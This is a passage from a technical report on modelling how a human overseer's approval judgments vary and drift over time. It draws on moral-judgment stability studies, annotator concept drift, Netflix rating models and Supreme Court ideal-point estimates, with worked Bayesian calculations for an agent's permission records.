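Close calls also create a problem for an agent that asks only when it is unsure, because it will mostly ask about the cases where the overseer's answers are least stable. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated this kind of questioning in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*. When the simulated person's answers were noisy only on close calls, choosing informative questions by a Bayesian method still beat choosing them at random. When the person's underlying weights varied from answer to answer, the method helped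 only if the variation was small. When the person's views changed drastically and each case had many features, the method did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, because it chose questions using answers from before the change.

The kidney studies were small, and their participants had nothing at stake. An overseer who approves real deletions might take more care.

### Moral judgments a week apart

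In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) questioned a larger group in three rounds, 6 to 8 days apart. People read six dilemmas in which one person's death would save five, and rated from 1 to 7 whether the character should act. The researchers changed the characters' names after the first round to make the dilemmas harder to recognise.

Between the first two rounds, the 288 participants changed 49% of their ratings, but most changes were small. Only 14% of all ratings crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. This rate ranged from 8% for the dilemma about a surgeon who could kill a patient for his organs to 20% for the one about a visitor to a chemical plant who could redirect poisonous gas. Between the second and third rounds, the overall rate was 12%. If slips alone caused the 14%, and each answer had a chance $e$ of going against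 the person's view, then $2e(1-e) = 0.14$ and $e$ is about 8%.

Over the first two rounds, 46% of participants never crossed the midpoint, 33% did so on one dilemma, and the rest on two or more, so the reversals did not come from a few careless people. A separate comparison in Rehren's *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* found that judgments about such dilemmas were about as stable as answers to two standard moral questionnaires, so the dilemmas' strangeness is probably not the main cause of the reversals.

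Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong conclude that the changes generally did not last. People who crossed the midpoint between the first two rounds had about five times the odds of crossing it again between the last two. With a base rate of 12%, this means that roughly a third of them crossed back, whereas about half would have done so if all the first crossings had been slips. This conversion is rough, because the odds come from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between people and dilemmas, and because some answers landed on the midpoint itself. Still, it suggests that the evidence is weaker than the fivefold odds make it sound, and it leaves room for a minority of changes that lasted at least a week.

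The participants' own accounts are consistent with this. About 16% said they had changed their mind about a dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it, and these people made 19% of the reversals between the first two rounds. People don't reliably report their own reasons, so neither figure gives a firm rate of genuine changes of mind.

### How judging changes a judge's standards

Sometimes a person's judgments change because she did not know exactly what she was looking for until she had judged a number of cases. This is different from making a slip or reversing a settled view. *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014) calls it concept evolution. For example, someone sorting web pages into "about travel" and "not about travel" has to decide where to put an airline's careers page, and her decision changes what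 "about travel" means to her.

In a 2016 talk, *Better Machine Learning Through Data*, their co-author Saleema Amershi gives the figures for one of the experiments. Nine machine-learning experts labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, each expert gave 81.7% of the pages the same label both times and changed about 37 labels. For six of the nine, significantly more labels changed in one direction than in the other. Random slips should move about as many labels from "yes" to "no" as from "no" to "yes". With two possible labels and 37 changes, a split of 25 to 12 or wider would be unlikely to occur by chance. Lopsided changes suggest that the person's standard had become stricter or looser, although two sessions can't show that the new standard lasted.

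Kulesza and colleagues responded with a tool that lets people sort items into named groups under each label. Someone deciding which pages are about cats might create one group for cat posters and another for lions, then move a whole group from "yes" to "no" if she decides it doesn't count. People using the tool revised their labels more often and ended up more consistent. If an overseer sorted her own decisions this way, she would also define the kinds of case herself, and moving one group would update all its old labels without the overseer model having to infer the change.

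*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) found the same process in people who grade the output of language models. The study's tool, EvalGen, helps people write criteria for good output and then checks automatic graders against the person's own grades. People needed criteria before they could grade, but they worked out which criteria they wanted by grading, which the researchers call criteria drift. Some criteria depended on the particular outputs a person had seen, so the person couldn't have written them in advance. *Agile Deliberation*, by Krishna, Fuxman and their co-authors, found a similar process in interviews with content moderators, who often started with a vague idea of what to remove and refined it as they went.

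An overseer's standards may therefore depend partly on what the agent asks her. If it asks her only about routine purchases, she may never work out what she thinks about unusual ones. Writing down all her rules at the start wouldn't solve this, because she wouldn't yet have seen the cases that shape them.

Later judgments may also be better than earlier ones. Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, had 25 people look for 20 persuasion techniques, such as flattery, in written dialogues. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others, and then the original 30 again from scratch. They kept only about 65% of their original technique labels. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between a person's first and second labels was 0.442, compared with about 0.32 between different people. Many changes replaced a vague technique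 with a more specific one. For instance, use of the label "liking" fell by 25%, while use of "labeling" rose by 46%.

A language model that saw 30 of the later examples scored 0.536 on the remaining dialogues, compared with 0.521 when it saw earlier ones. The difference is small and may not come from practice alone, because the researchers held a question session after the first round. The later labels and the test labels came after that session, while the earlier labels came before it.

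If practice does improve judgment, an overseer's earliest labels on an unfamiliar kind of case deserve less trust than the same number of later labels. After 29 weeks she has judged only 29 deletions, and she may still be forming her standard. Asking her to judge a few of the earliest deletions again would show whether she still agrees with her first labels.

### What one contrary label is worth

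Suppose the overseer has refused deletions so far, and that 15% of her answers go against her own view without any change of mind. This is close to the rate for the hardest kidney cases. Before any contrary label arrives, the model gives a 2% chance that her view has shifted. If it has, she approves a deletion 85% of the time. Assume also that her labels are independent once her view is fixed. After $k$ approvals in a row, Bayes' rule gives

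$$P(\text{shift}) = \frac{0.02 \times 0.85^k}{0.02 \times 0.85^k + 0.98 \times 0.15^k}.$$

After one approval, this is $0.017/(0.017+0.147)$, or 10.4%. After three, it is 78.8%. A refusal in addition to those three would cancel one approval and bring the figure back to 39.6%.

The result depends heavily on the slip rate:

| Answers against her own view | After one contrary label | After two | After three |
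|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 67% | 99.5% | nearly 100% |
| 5% | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 15% | 10% | 40% | 79% |
| 30% | 5% | 10% | 21% |

Each row uses one slip rate for her, both before and after a shift. The 1% row matches the easy kidney cases, and the 15% row matches the hard ones. A single approval to delete a certain kind of record is strong evidence that something has changed if such deletions are an obvious "no" for her, but weak evidence if they are a close call. A model with a single slip rate for all cases would update too slowly on clear cases and too quickly on borderline ones.

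Noise therefore limits how fast a model should react, just as a larger $s^2$ lengthens the best window. At a slip rate of 15%, an agent that changed its mind after every contrary label would do so wrongly about once in seven labels. If it waited for three contrary labels in a row, it would be wrong about once in 350 labels and would take about four labels on average to notice a genuine shift. At 60 labels a week, the rate for spending, it would raise a false alarm about every six weeks and notice a shift in about half a day, while at one label a week, the rate for deletion, these times would be about seven years and a month.

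After three approvals, there is still a 21% chance that she opposes deletions, which is too high for an irreversible act. A fourth approval would make it 95% likely that her view has shifted.

The calculation assumes that the labels are independent, but answers given in one sitting rarely are. If three approvals all come from the same misunderstanding about which records have backups, they count as little more than one label, and the probability stays near 10%.

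Slips may also lean toward permissiveness. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studied people who rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. The less consistent half rated the requests 13 points less harmful on average. Some of this difference may be arithmetic, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. But reflexive approvals by the testers of Anthropic's coding agent suggest a similar lean.

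Suppose the overseer approves by reflex 15% of the time when she is against something, but refuses by mistake only 2% of the time when she is in favour. From the same 2% prior, one approval after a history of refusals raises the chance of a shift to 12%, while one refusal after a history of approvals raises it to 46%. An agent should therefore react faster to a new refusal than to a new approval. Wrongly acting on a refusal is also usually safer than wrongly acting on an approval.

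Designers can estimate an overseer's slip rate by mixing a few old cases in with the new ones. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes a similar check for paid annotators, and allows for some disagreement even from those who take full care. An overseer who slips 15% of the time will give different answers to about a quarter of repeated cases. The estimate is imprecise. If 10 of 40 repeats differ, the slip rate could plausibly be anything from 6% to 26%. The gap between repeats also has to be long enough for her to forget her first answer, but short enough that few of her judgments really change in the meantime.

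### A probability or no settled view

Suppose the overseer has judged the same request to share a customer file ten times, approving it seven times and refusing it three, in no particular order. A model could store this as a 70% chance of approval, or record that she has no settled view.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the choice depends on why a person's answers vary. If she picks one option 75% of the time because she weighs real considerations differently on different days, they accept that she has a weak preference, which a model can reasonably learn. But she may have no preference and answer only because someone asked. Her answers may also depend on the wording or order of the question, in which case the designers should fix the question.

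Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, the set of chatbot ratings that PEARL's designers also used, and found 44 cases in which the same person had rated an identical exchange at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers judged that 57% of these cases reflected no real preference, and that in 32% the person had constructed one on the spot. These percentages depend on their reading of the content and cover only ratings that changed by at least 15 points, so they don't show how common ratings without a real preference are overall.

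One objection is that a richer noise model, with a separate error rate for each person and item, could account for all of this. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that an answer with no preference behind it needs different treatment from one that depends on context, which a single error rate can't provide. The objection seems right for predicting the overseer's next answer, since 70% is the best forecast in either case, but the difference matters when the agent has to act. Boerstler and colleagues make a similar point about people who are indifferent between two patients. These people may follow a stable strategy even though their answers vary, but the outcome still matters to the patients.

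A stored probability is therefore enough for routine, reversible matters, where the agent can take the more likely option. For deleting or sharing data, the agent should treat an unstable record as no permission, and either ask each time or leave the data alone. Storing the counts behind each probability also helps. One approval and one refusal give the same 50% as 50 of each, but asking again is informative only in the first case. After 100 evenly split answers to the same request, the agent would learn more by asking what her decision depends on.

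Designers could instead discard unstable answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports that weak preferences often failed to repeat, so the researchers kept only comparisons in which people had called one response much better, which left 291 of 673 clear choices between two responses. Filtering an overseer's labels this way would remove those closest to the line between what she approves and what she refuses. Boerstler and colleagues note that these labels are the most informative about where that line runs.

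A simpler remedy is to let her say she is undecided. Ghafouri and colleagues note that the distribution of survey answers can change dramatically when people can choose "I don't know". If she can choose only "approve" or "refuse", the agent records a view even when she has none.

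## Long records of real people's ratings and votes

Asking people the same question again after a few days or weeks mostly measures response noise. Researchers use long dated records, such as film ratings and court votes, to follow one person's judgments over years. These records rarely contain the same case twice, so a model has to infer what changed from judgments of different cases.

### Film ratings, with and without fading

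*Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* (Koren, 2009) used more than 100 million dated ratings that Netflix released for a contest to improve its recommendations. About 480,000 subscribers rated 17,770 films from one to five stars between the end of 1999 and the end of 2005. The average subscriber rated 208 films on 40 different days. The test set held 1.4 million ratings, each made later than the same subscriber's ratings in the training data.

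Koren first tried giving old ratings exponentially less weight. He tested many decay rates on two kinds of model, one that uses a person's ratings of similar films and one that describes films and people by a list of numerical factors. Both models predicted better as the decay got slower, and best with no decay.

This was true even though people's ratings changed over time. In early 2004, the average rating jumped from about 3.4 stars to more than 3.6, even among people who had been rating films since before 2003. Koren traced part of the rise to people choosing films that suited them better, and part to a one-time upward shift in how they used the scale. A change in Netflix's wording for the stars may have caused that shift. An overseer's answers could shift in the same way if developers reworded the approval prompt, even if her views had not changed.

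Koren says fading hurt anyway because many old preferences still held, and because old ratings also helped the model learn which films appeal to the same people. Those patterns stay useful after one person's taste has changed. The second reason is much weaker for a model of a single overseer, because it has no other people's labels to combine with hers.

### Lasting taste, slow drift and single days

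Koren's alternative gives every rating full weight in training and adds terms for the ways people change. Its simplest version ignores individual tastes and predicts the rating that user $u$ gives film $i$ on day $t$ as

$$\hat r_{ui}(t) = \mu + b_i(t) + b_u(t).$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all ratings, $b_i(t)$ is how far the film's ratings are above that average, and $b_u(t)$ is how generous the user is. If the average is 3.7, *Titanic* gets 0.5 more than the average film, and Joe gives 0.3 less than the average user, the prediction for Joe and *Titanic* is 3.9.

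The user's generosity has a lasting part, a drifting part and a part for the single day:

$$b_u(t) = b_u + \alpha_u\,\mathrm{sign}(t-t_u)\,|t-t_u|^{0.4} + b_{u,t}.$$

The date $t_u$ is the average date of the user's ratings, and $\alpha_u$ sets the direction and speed of the drift. The exponent makes the drift slow down further from the average date, so a rating 1,000 days away shifts only 2.5 times as far as one 100 days away. The last term, $b_{u,t}$, affects only the ratings from day $t$. It can account for a good mood, a comparison with other films rated that day, or a different family member using the account. Films get a lasting term and a separate adjustment for each period of about ten weeks. Training also penalises large values of every term, so a single-day term stays small unless that day's ratings clearly differ from the user's habits.

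The table gives the typical error in stars (the root mean square) as Koren let more things change:

| What can change over time | Error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9799 |
| Films' popularity | 0.9771 |
| Popularity and slow drift in generosity | 0.9731 |
| Popularity and a more flexible curve for generosity | 0.9714 |
| Popularity, slow drift and single days | 0.9605 |
| Popularity, flexible curve and single days | 0.9603 |
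| Popularity, slow drift, single days and how strongly a user's ratings follow a film's popularity | 0.9555 |

Single-day terms lowered the error about three times as much as slow drift did, even though the model has to set them to zero for many test ratings because it has no other rating by that user from the same day. A shorter, later version of *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* explains that these terms clean the training data. If a user gave unusually high ratings one evening, the model attributes them to that evening and doesn't change its estimate of the user's lasting habits.

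Improvements this small mattered because contestants were competing within a narrow range. Netflix's own system had an error of 0.9514, and the winning entry reached 0.8554 after almost three years of work. Koren was on the winning team, and Communications of the ACM described his work on changes over time as an important part of the team's success.

The full model adds individual tastes. Each film has a score on each of several factors, such as how much action it contains, and each user has a liking for each factor. Every liking has the same three parts as generosity:

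$$p_{uk}(t) = p_{uk} + \alpha_{uk}\,\mathrm{sign}(t-t_u)\,|t-t_u|^{0.4} + p_{uk,t},$$

where $k$ is the factor. With 20 factors, letting these things change lowered the error from 0.9032 to 0.8891. That was slightly better than a model with 200 factors and no change over time, at 0.8911. With 200 factors and change over time, the error was 0.8799.

In Koren's model based on similar films, a person's old rating has less influence on a prediction the further apart the two are in time, at a rate the model learns for each person. But the model still trains on the old rating at full weight. Reducing the influence of old ratings in this way lowered the error from 0.9002 to 0.8885. An overseer model could similarly rely less on a two-year-old refusal to predict today's answer, while still learning from it what the person objected to at the time.

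A single-day term would also be useful for an overseer who sometimes clicks through requests without much thought. Suppose she has always refused deletions, there is a 2% chance that her view has changed, and a changed view would make her approve every time. If she normally approves by mistake 2% of the time, one approved deletion raises the chance that her view has changed to about 50%. But if she has spent the day approving things she had always refused, and her chance of a mistaken approval that day is 80%, the same approval raises it to only 2.5%. The term has to cover all kinds of case, because if spending had its own single-day terms, the model could treat a new view on spending as a run of odd days.

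### Later tests with books and films

Nobody seems to have settled how far Koren's result on fading holds elsewhere. Lavoura, Jungnickel and Vinagre (2025), in *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems*, tested a related question using ratings from the book site Goodreads. They trained three recommenders on ratings through 2013, then again with the 2014 ratings added. To create a change, they gave half the books in the 2014 data new identities, so the recommenders treated them as unfamiliar. They scored each recommender by how often a five-star book held back from training appeared among its top 20 recommendations.

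Adding the second year raised scores on 2014 choices by 18 to 28 percentage points. Scores on 2013 choices changed by +3.8, +0.8 and −1.1 points, so the models learned the new material and kept nearly all of the old. But a book with a new identity doesn't contradict an old rating the way an overseer's reversal would. Retraining also included people's later choices, which may have improved the 2013 scores. Lavoura and colleagues call their results preliminary and did not test fading.

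The MovieLens experiment by Zeng and colleagues gives more direct evidence, since it used real choices with no artificial change. Replaying old data did not make predictions of later choices worse.

Some recent systems nevertheless treat film tastes as short-lived. *MemRec* (2026) uses rules written by a language model to decide which past interactions matter. An interaction just over a year old keeps about 0.01% of its weight under the rules for films and television, and about 48% under the rules for books. These rates are a language model's proposals, and Koren's trials on film ratings suggest that film tastes last longer.

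### Judges whose positions follow a random walk

US Supreme Court justices leave a smaller record, but it covers far more years per person, and their votes are more like an overseer's approvals than film ratings are. Martin and Quinn (2002), in *Dynamic Ideal Point Estimation via Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, modelled the votes of 29 justices in 3,450 non-unanimous cases between 1953 and 1999. In each case, a justice voted to reverse or affirm a lower court's decision.

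The model gives justice $j$ a position $\theta_{t,j}$ on a left–right line in year $t$, and predicts the vote in case $k$ as

$$P(\text{reverse}) = \Phi(\alpha_k + \beta_k\,\theta_{t,j}),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any score into a probability. The number $\alpha_k$ says how strongly the case favours reversal for a justice at zero, and $\beta_k$ says how sharply, and in which direction, it divides left from right. The model learns all of these from the votes. Each position follows the kind of random walk described earlier for an overseer's coefficients:

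$$\theta_{t,j} = \theta_{t-1,j} + \delta, \qquad \delta \sim N(0, q).$$

Martin and Quinn chose the step variance $q$ themselves. Setting $q$ to 0 fixes a justice's position for life, while a very large $q$ makes the model estimate each year separately, from about 70 cases. They used 0.1 for every justice except William O. Douglas, which makes a typical yearly step about 0.3 on a scale where most justices lay between −2 and 3. They used 0.001 for Douglas, who was far to the left of the others and heard few cases towards the end of his career.

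A worked example shows what the choice costs. Suppose that one year's votes, taken alone, would locate a justice with a variance of 0.05, and that the model uses only the votes cast so far. In the long run, the three values Martin and Quinn discuss would behave like this:

| Step variance $q$ | Share of a surprise the estimate takes up each year | Years to follow 90% of a sudden move | Standard error of the position |
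|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73% | 2 | 0.19 |
| 0.01 | 36% | 6 | 0.13 |
| 0.001 | 13% | 17 | 0.08 |

A large step lets the model quickly follow a real change in a justice's position, but it also makes one odd year look like a change. With a small step, the estimates are smooth and precise but can be wrong for over a decade after a justice has changed.

Historians have an easier task than an overseer model, because they can use later votes to correct their estimates of earlier positions, as Martin and Quinn did. An overseer model has to act before the later labels exist. The Martin-Quinn Scores website has continued to release new estimates each year.

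The choice of step also affects whether justices seem to change. With a step of 0.01, several still showed clear trends, but near 0.001 their positions barely changed. Letting positions move improved the fit only a little, from 74% of votes classified correctly to 76%. Always guessing "reverse" would have been right for 63%. The model had been fitted to these same votes, so its accuracy on future votes could be lower.

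Epstein, Martin and colleagues (2007), in *Ideological Drift Among Supreme Court Justices*, used the same method to study how common change is. They found that, of the 26 justices who had served at least ten years since 1937, 22 drifted and four stayed roughly where they were. Twelve moved left, seven moved right and three moved in both directions at different times, although elsewhere the paper gives the number who became more liberal as eleven.

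Several justices shifted mainly in their early years on the Court. Earl Warren became more liberal after his first two years and then hardly changed, and Anthony Kennedy drifted left early on and had been steady since the early 1990s. This fits the finding that people's standards develop as they judge more cases, and is another reason to recheck an overseer's earliest labels. Asking her whether she has changed may not give a reliable answer. Harry Blackmun, the best-known case of drift, once told a reporter that he was no more liberal than before and that the Court had moved instead.

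The count of 22 justices shouldn't be used to estimate how often overseers' views change. These justices served for a decade or more, and the method counts any reliable difference between years, even if it has little effect on most votes. Small shifts in a justice's views can still decide close cases. Epstein and colleagues estimate that if Sandra Day O'Connor had kept her initial views, she would probably not have cast the fifth vote to uphold a law school's affirmative action programme in 2003.

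### When one line hides several kinds of case

Using a single left–right position for a justice assumes that their views on all subjects move together. Martin and Quinn had some support for this, since an earlier analysis of theirs placed about 93% of cases from 1981 to 1985 on one dimension. But if an overseer became stricter about spending and more relaxed about scheduling, a model with one "permissiveness" score could show no change. It could also show her becoming stricter when she hadn't, if more of the requests concerned subjects on which she had always been strict.

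Lauderdale and Clark (2012), in *The Supreme Court's Many Median Justices*, argue that the justices' scores have this problem. The scores put the Court's most conservative moment between 1937 and 2009 in the 1972 term, when it decided *Roe v. Wade* by seven votes to two. Hugo Black is a clearer example of a justice whose views differed by subject. Between October 1967 and May 1969, he ranked as the most conservative of the nine justices in cases about criminal procedure and civil rights, and as the third most liberal in the other cases.

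Lauderdale and Clark let the order of the justices differ from case to case. To predict the votes in one case, they find the left–right order that best fits the votes in all the others, giving each of those a weight of

$$w = \alpha^{I}\,\beta^{C}\,\tau^{T}.$$

$T$ is the number of years between the two cases. $I$ is 0 if they concern the same issue, 1 if they share only a broad area of law and 2 otherwise. $C$ is the number of citations it takes to get from one case to the other. Each base is a discount factor, chosen to minimise mistakes across about 36,000 votes:

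| Which other cases count less | Wrong predictions | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,148 | – |
| Those from other years | 2,944 | 6.5% |
| Those far away in the citation network | 2,833 | 10.0% |
| Those on other issues | 2,792 | 11.3% |
| All of the above | 2,534 | 19.5% |

So fading helped with these real people, unlike in Koren's trials, but separating subjects helped more. When Lauderdale and Clark shuffled dates and subjects among the cases, the improvement disappeared, so it did not come merely from using a more flexible model.

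The best discount for age also depended on whether the model could tell cases apart by subject. When the model used age alone, the best factor was 0.18 a year, so a case from two years away kept 3% of its weight. When it also used subject and citations, the best factor was 0.75, and the same case kept 56%. Lauderdale and Clark explain that discounting heavily on several measures at once leaves too few cases to learn from. In the combined version, a case on the same issue from eight years away counted about as much as one from the same year in a different area of law, if both were equally close in citations. This is a reason to trust an old deletion label over a new purchase label when predicting an overseer's view of deletion.

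Rare subjects remained difficult. The combined weights did worse than simpler ones in two small areas of law, with 46 and 17 cases, where the method had too little data left. The overseer's 29 deletion labels fall in the same range. The test was also easier than an overseer model's task, because it used votes cast after each case as well as before it.

### Successive batches of feedback for chatbots

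Chatbot developers also update models with human judgments collected over time, but often because the cases being judged have changed, which is called virtual drift. In its 2023 report on Llama 2, Meta described collecting people's comparisons of chatbot answers in roughly weekly batches. Each new version of the chatbot answered differently from the last, and the reward model that scored the answers became less accurate unless it also trained on comparisons of the new ones.

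Meta then trained the chatbot on its own highest-scoring answers. Up to the third version, Meta took these only from the previous version. The third version was better overall but worse at writing rhyming lines in poems. Meta then included the best answers from all earlier versions and reported a considerable improvement, though it gave no figures. For Llama 3, in 2024, Meta trained the reward model on all the comparisons it had collected, and the chatbot mainly on the most recent batches.

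The reward model is more similar to an overseer model, and its developers kept the old labels. But those labels came from many people. If one annotator changed her mind, her new answers would barely affect the total, and the developers didn't need to find out which of her old answers still held.

### Why these records disagree with the simulations

When researchers simulated large changes in preference, discounting older data helped NS-DPO and selective forgetting helped PEARL, but Koren's predictions were best when older ratings were not discounted. The difference depends largely on how far preferences move compared with how well that movement can be detected from the labels.

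The earlier formula for the best window makes this concrete. Suppose a model has to learn $k$ things about a person from $N$ labels with noise variance $s^2$. The noise part of its squared error is then about $ks^2/n$ for a window of $n$ labels, and with steady drift the best window is $(2ks^2/d^2)^{1/3}$. This covers the whole record unless the total drift, $D = dN$, is larger than

$$D^* = s\sqrt{\frac{2k}{N}}.$$

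Below that limit, dropping old labels adds more noise than it removes lag. Rough values for four records are:

| Record | Noise $s$ | Things to learn $k$ | Labels $N$ | Drift needed before a shorter window helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Netflix user, 20 tastes | 0.9 stars | 20 | 208 | 0.39 stars |
| Artificial preferences of Son and colleagues | 0.5 | 8 | about 2,000 | 4.5 percentage points |
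| Overseer on spending | 0.3 | 1 | 1,740 | 1 point |
| Overseer on deletion | 0.3 | 1 | 29 | 8 points |

Koren's slow-drift terms for generosity removed about as much squared error as a constant mistake of 0.09 stars would cause. Since an average over the whole record lags by about half the total drift, this suggests a drift of roughly 0.2 stars, well below the limit of 0.39. For generosity alone, with $k = 1$, the limit would be only 0.09 stars, so some fading might have helped. But fading everything at a single rate also discards evidence about tastes, which are harder to learn. In the simulations, drift was far above the limit because preferences changed drastically and the simulated people seldom contradicted themselves.

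The comparisons also differed. In the simulations, discounting was mostly compared with models that could not represent change and so could only average old and new preferences. Koren's best model had terms for change, so it could keep the old ratings without treating them as current. Experiments by Son and colleagues showed that supplying the date alone may not be enough.

Koren's result is also an average over 480,000 people. Fading old ratings could have helped the few whose tastes reversed and still raised the overall error, so the result doesn't mean that an overseer's 1,740 outdated refusals should keep their full weight after she starts approving purchases. Koren's slow-drift term wouldn't handle that change well either. Its curve is steepest at the average date of a person's labels and levels off from there. For spending in week 30, that date would be about week 15. A model of her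 would need a term for a sudden change in one kind of case, with a date learned from her labels.
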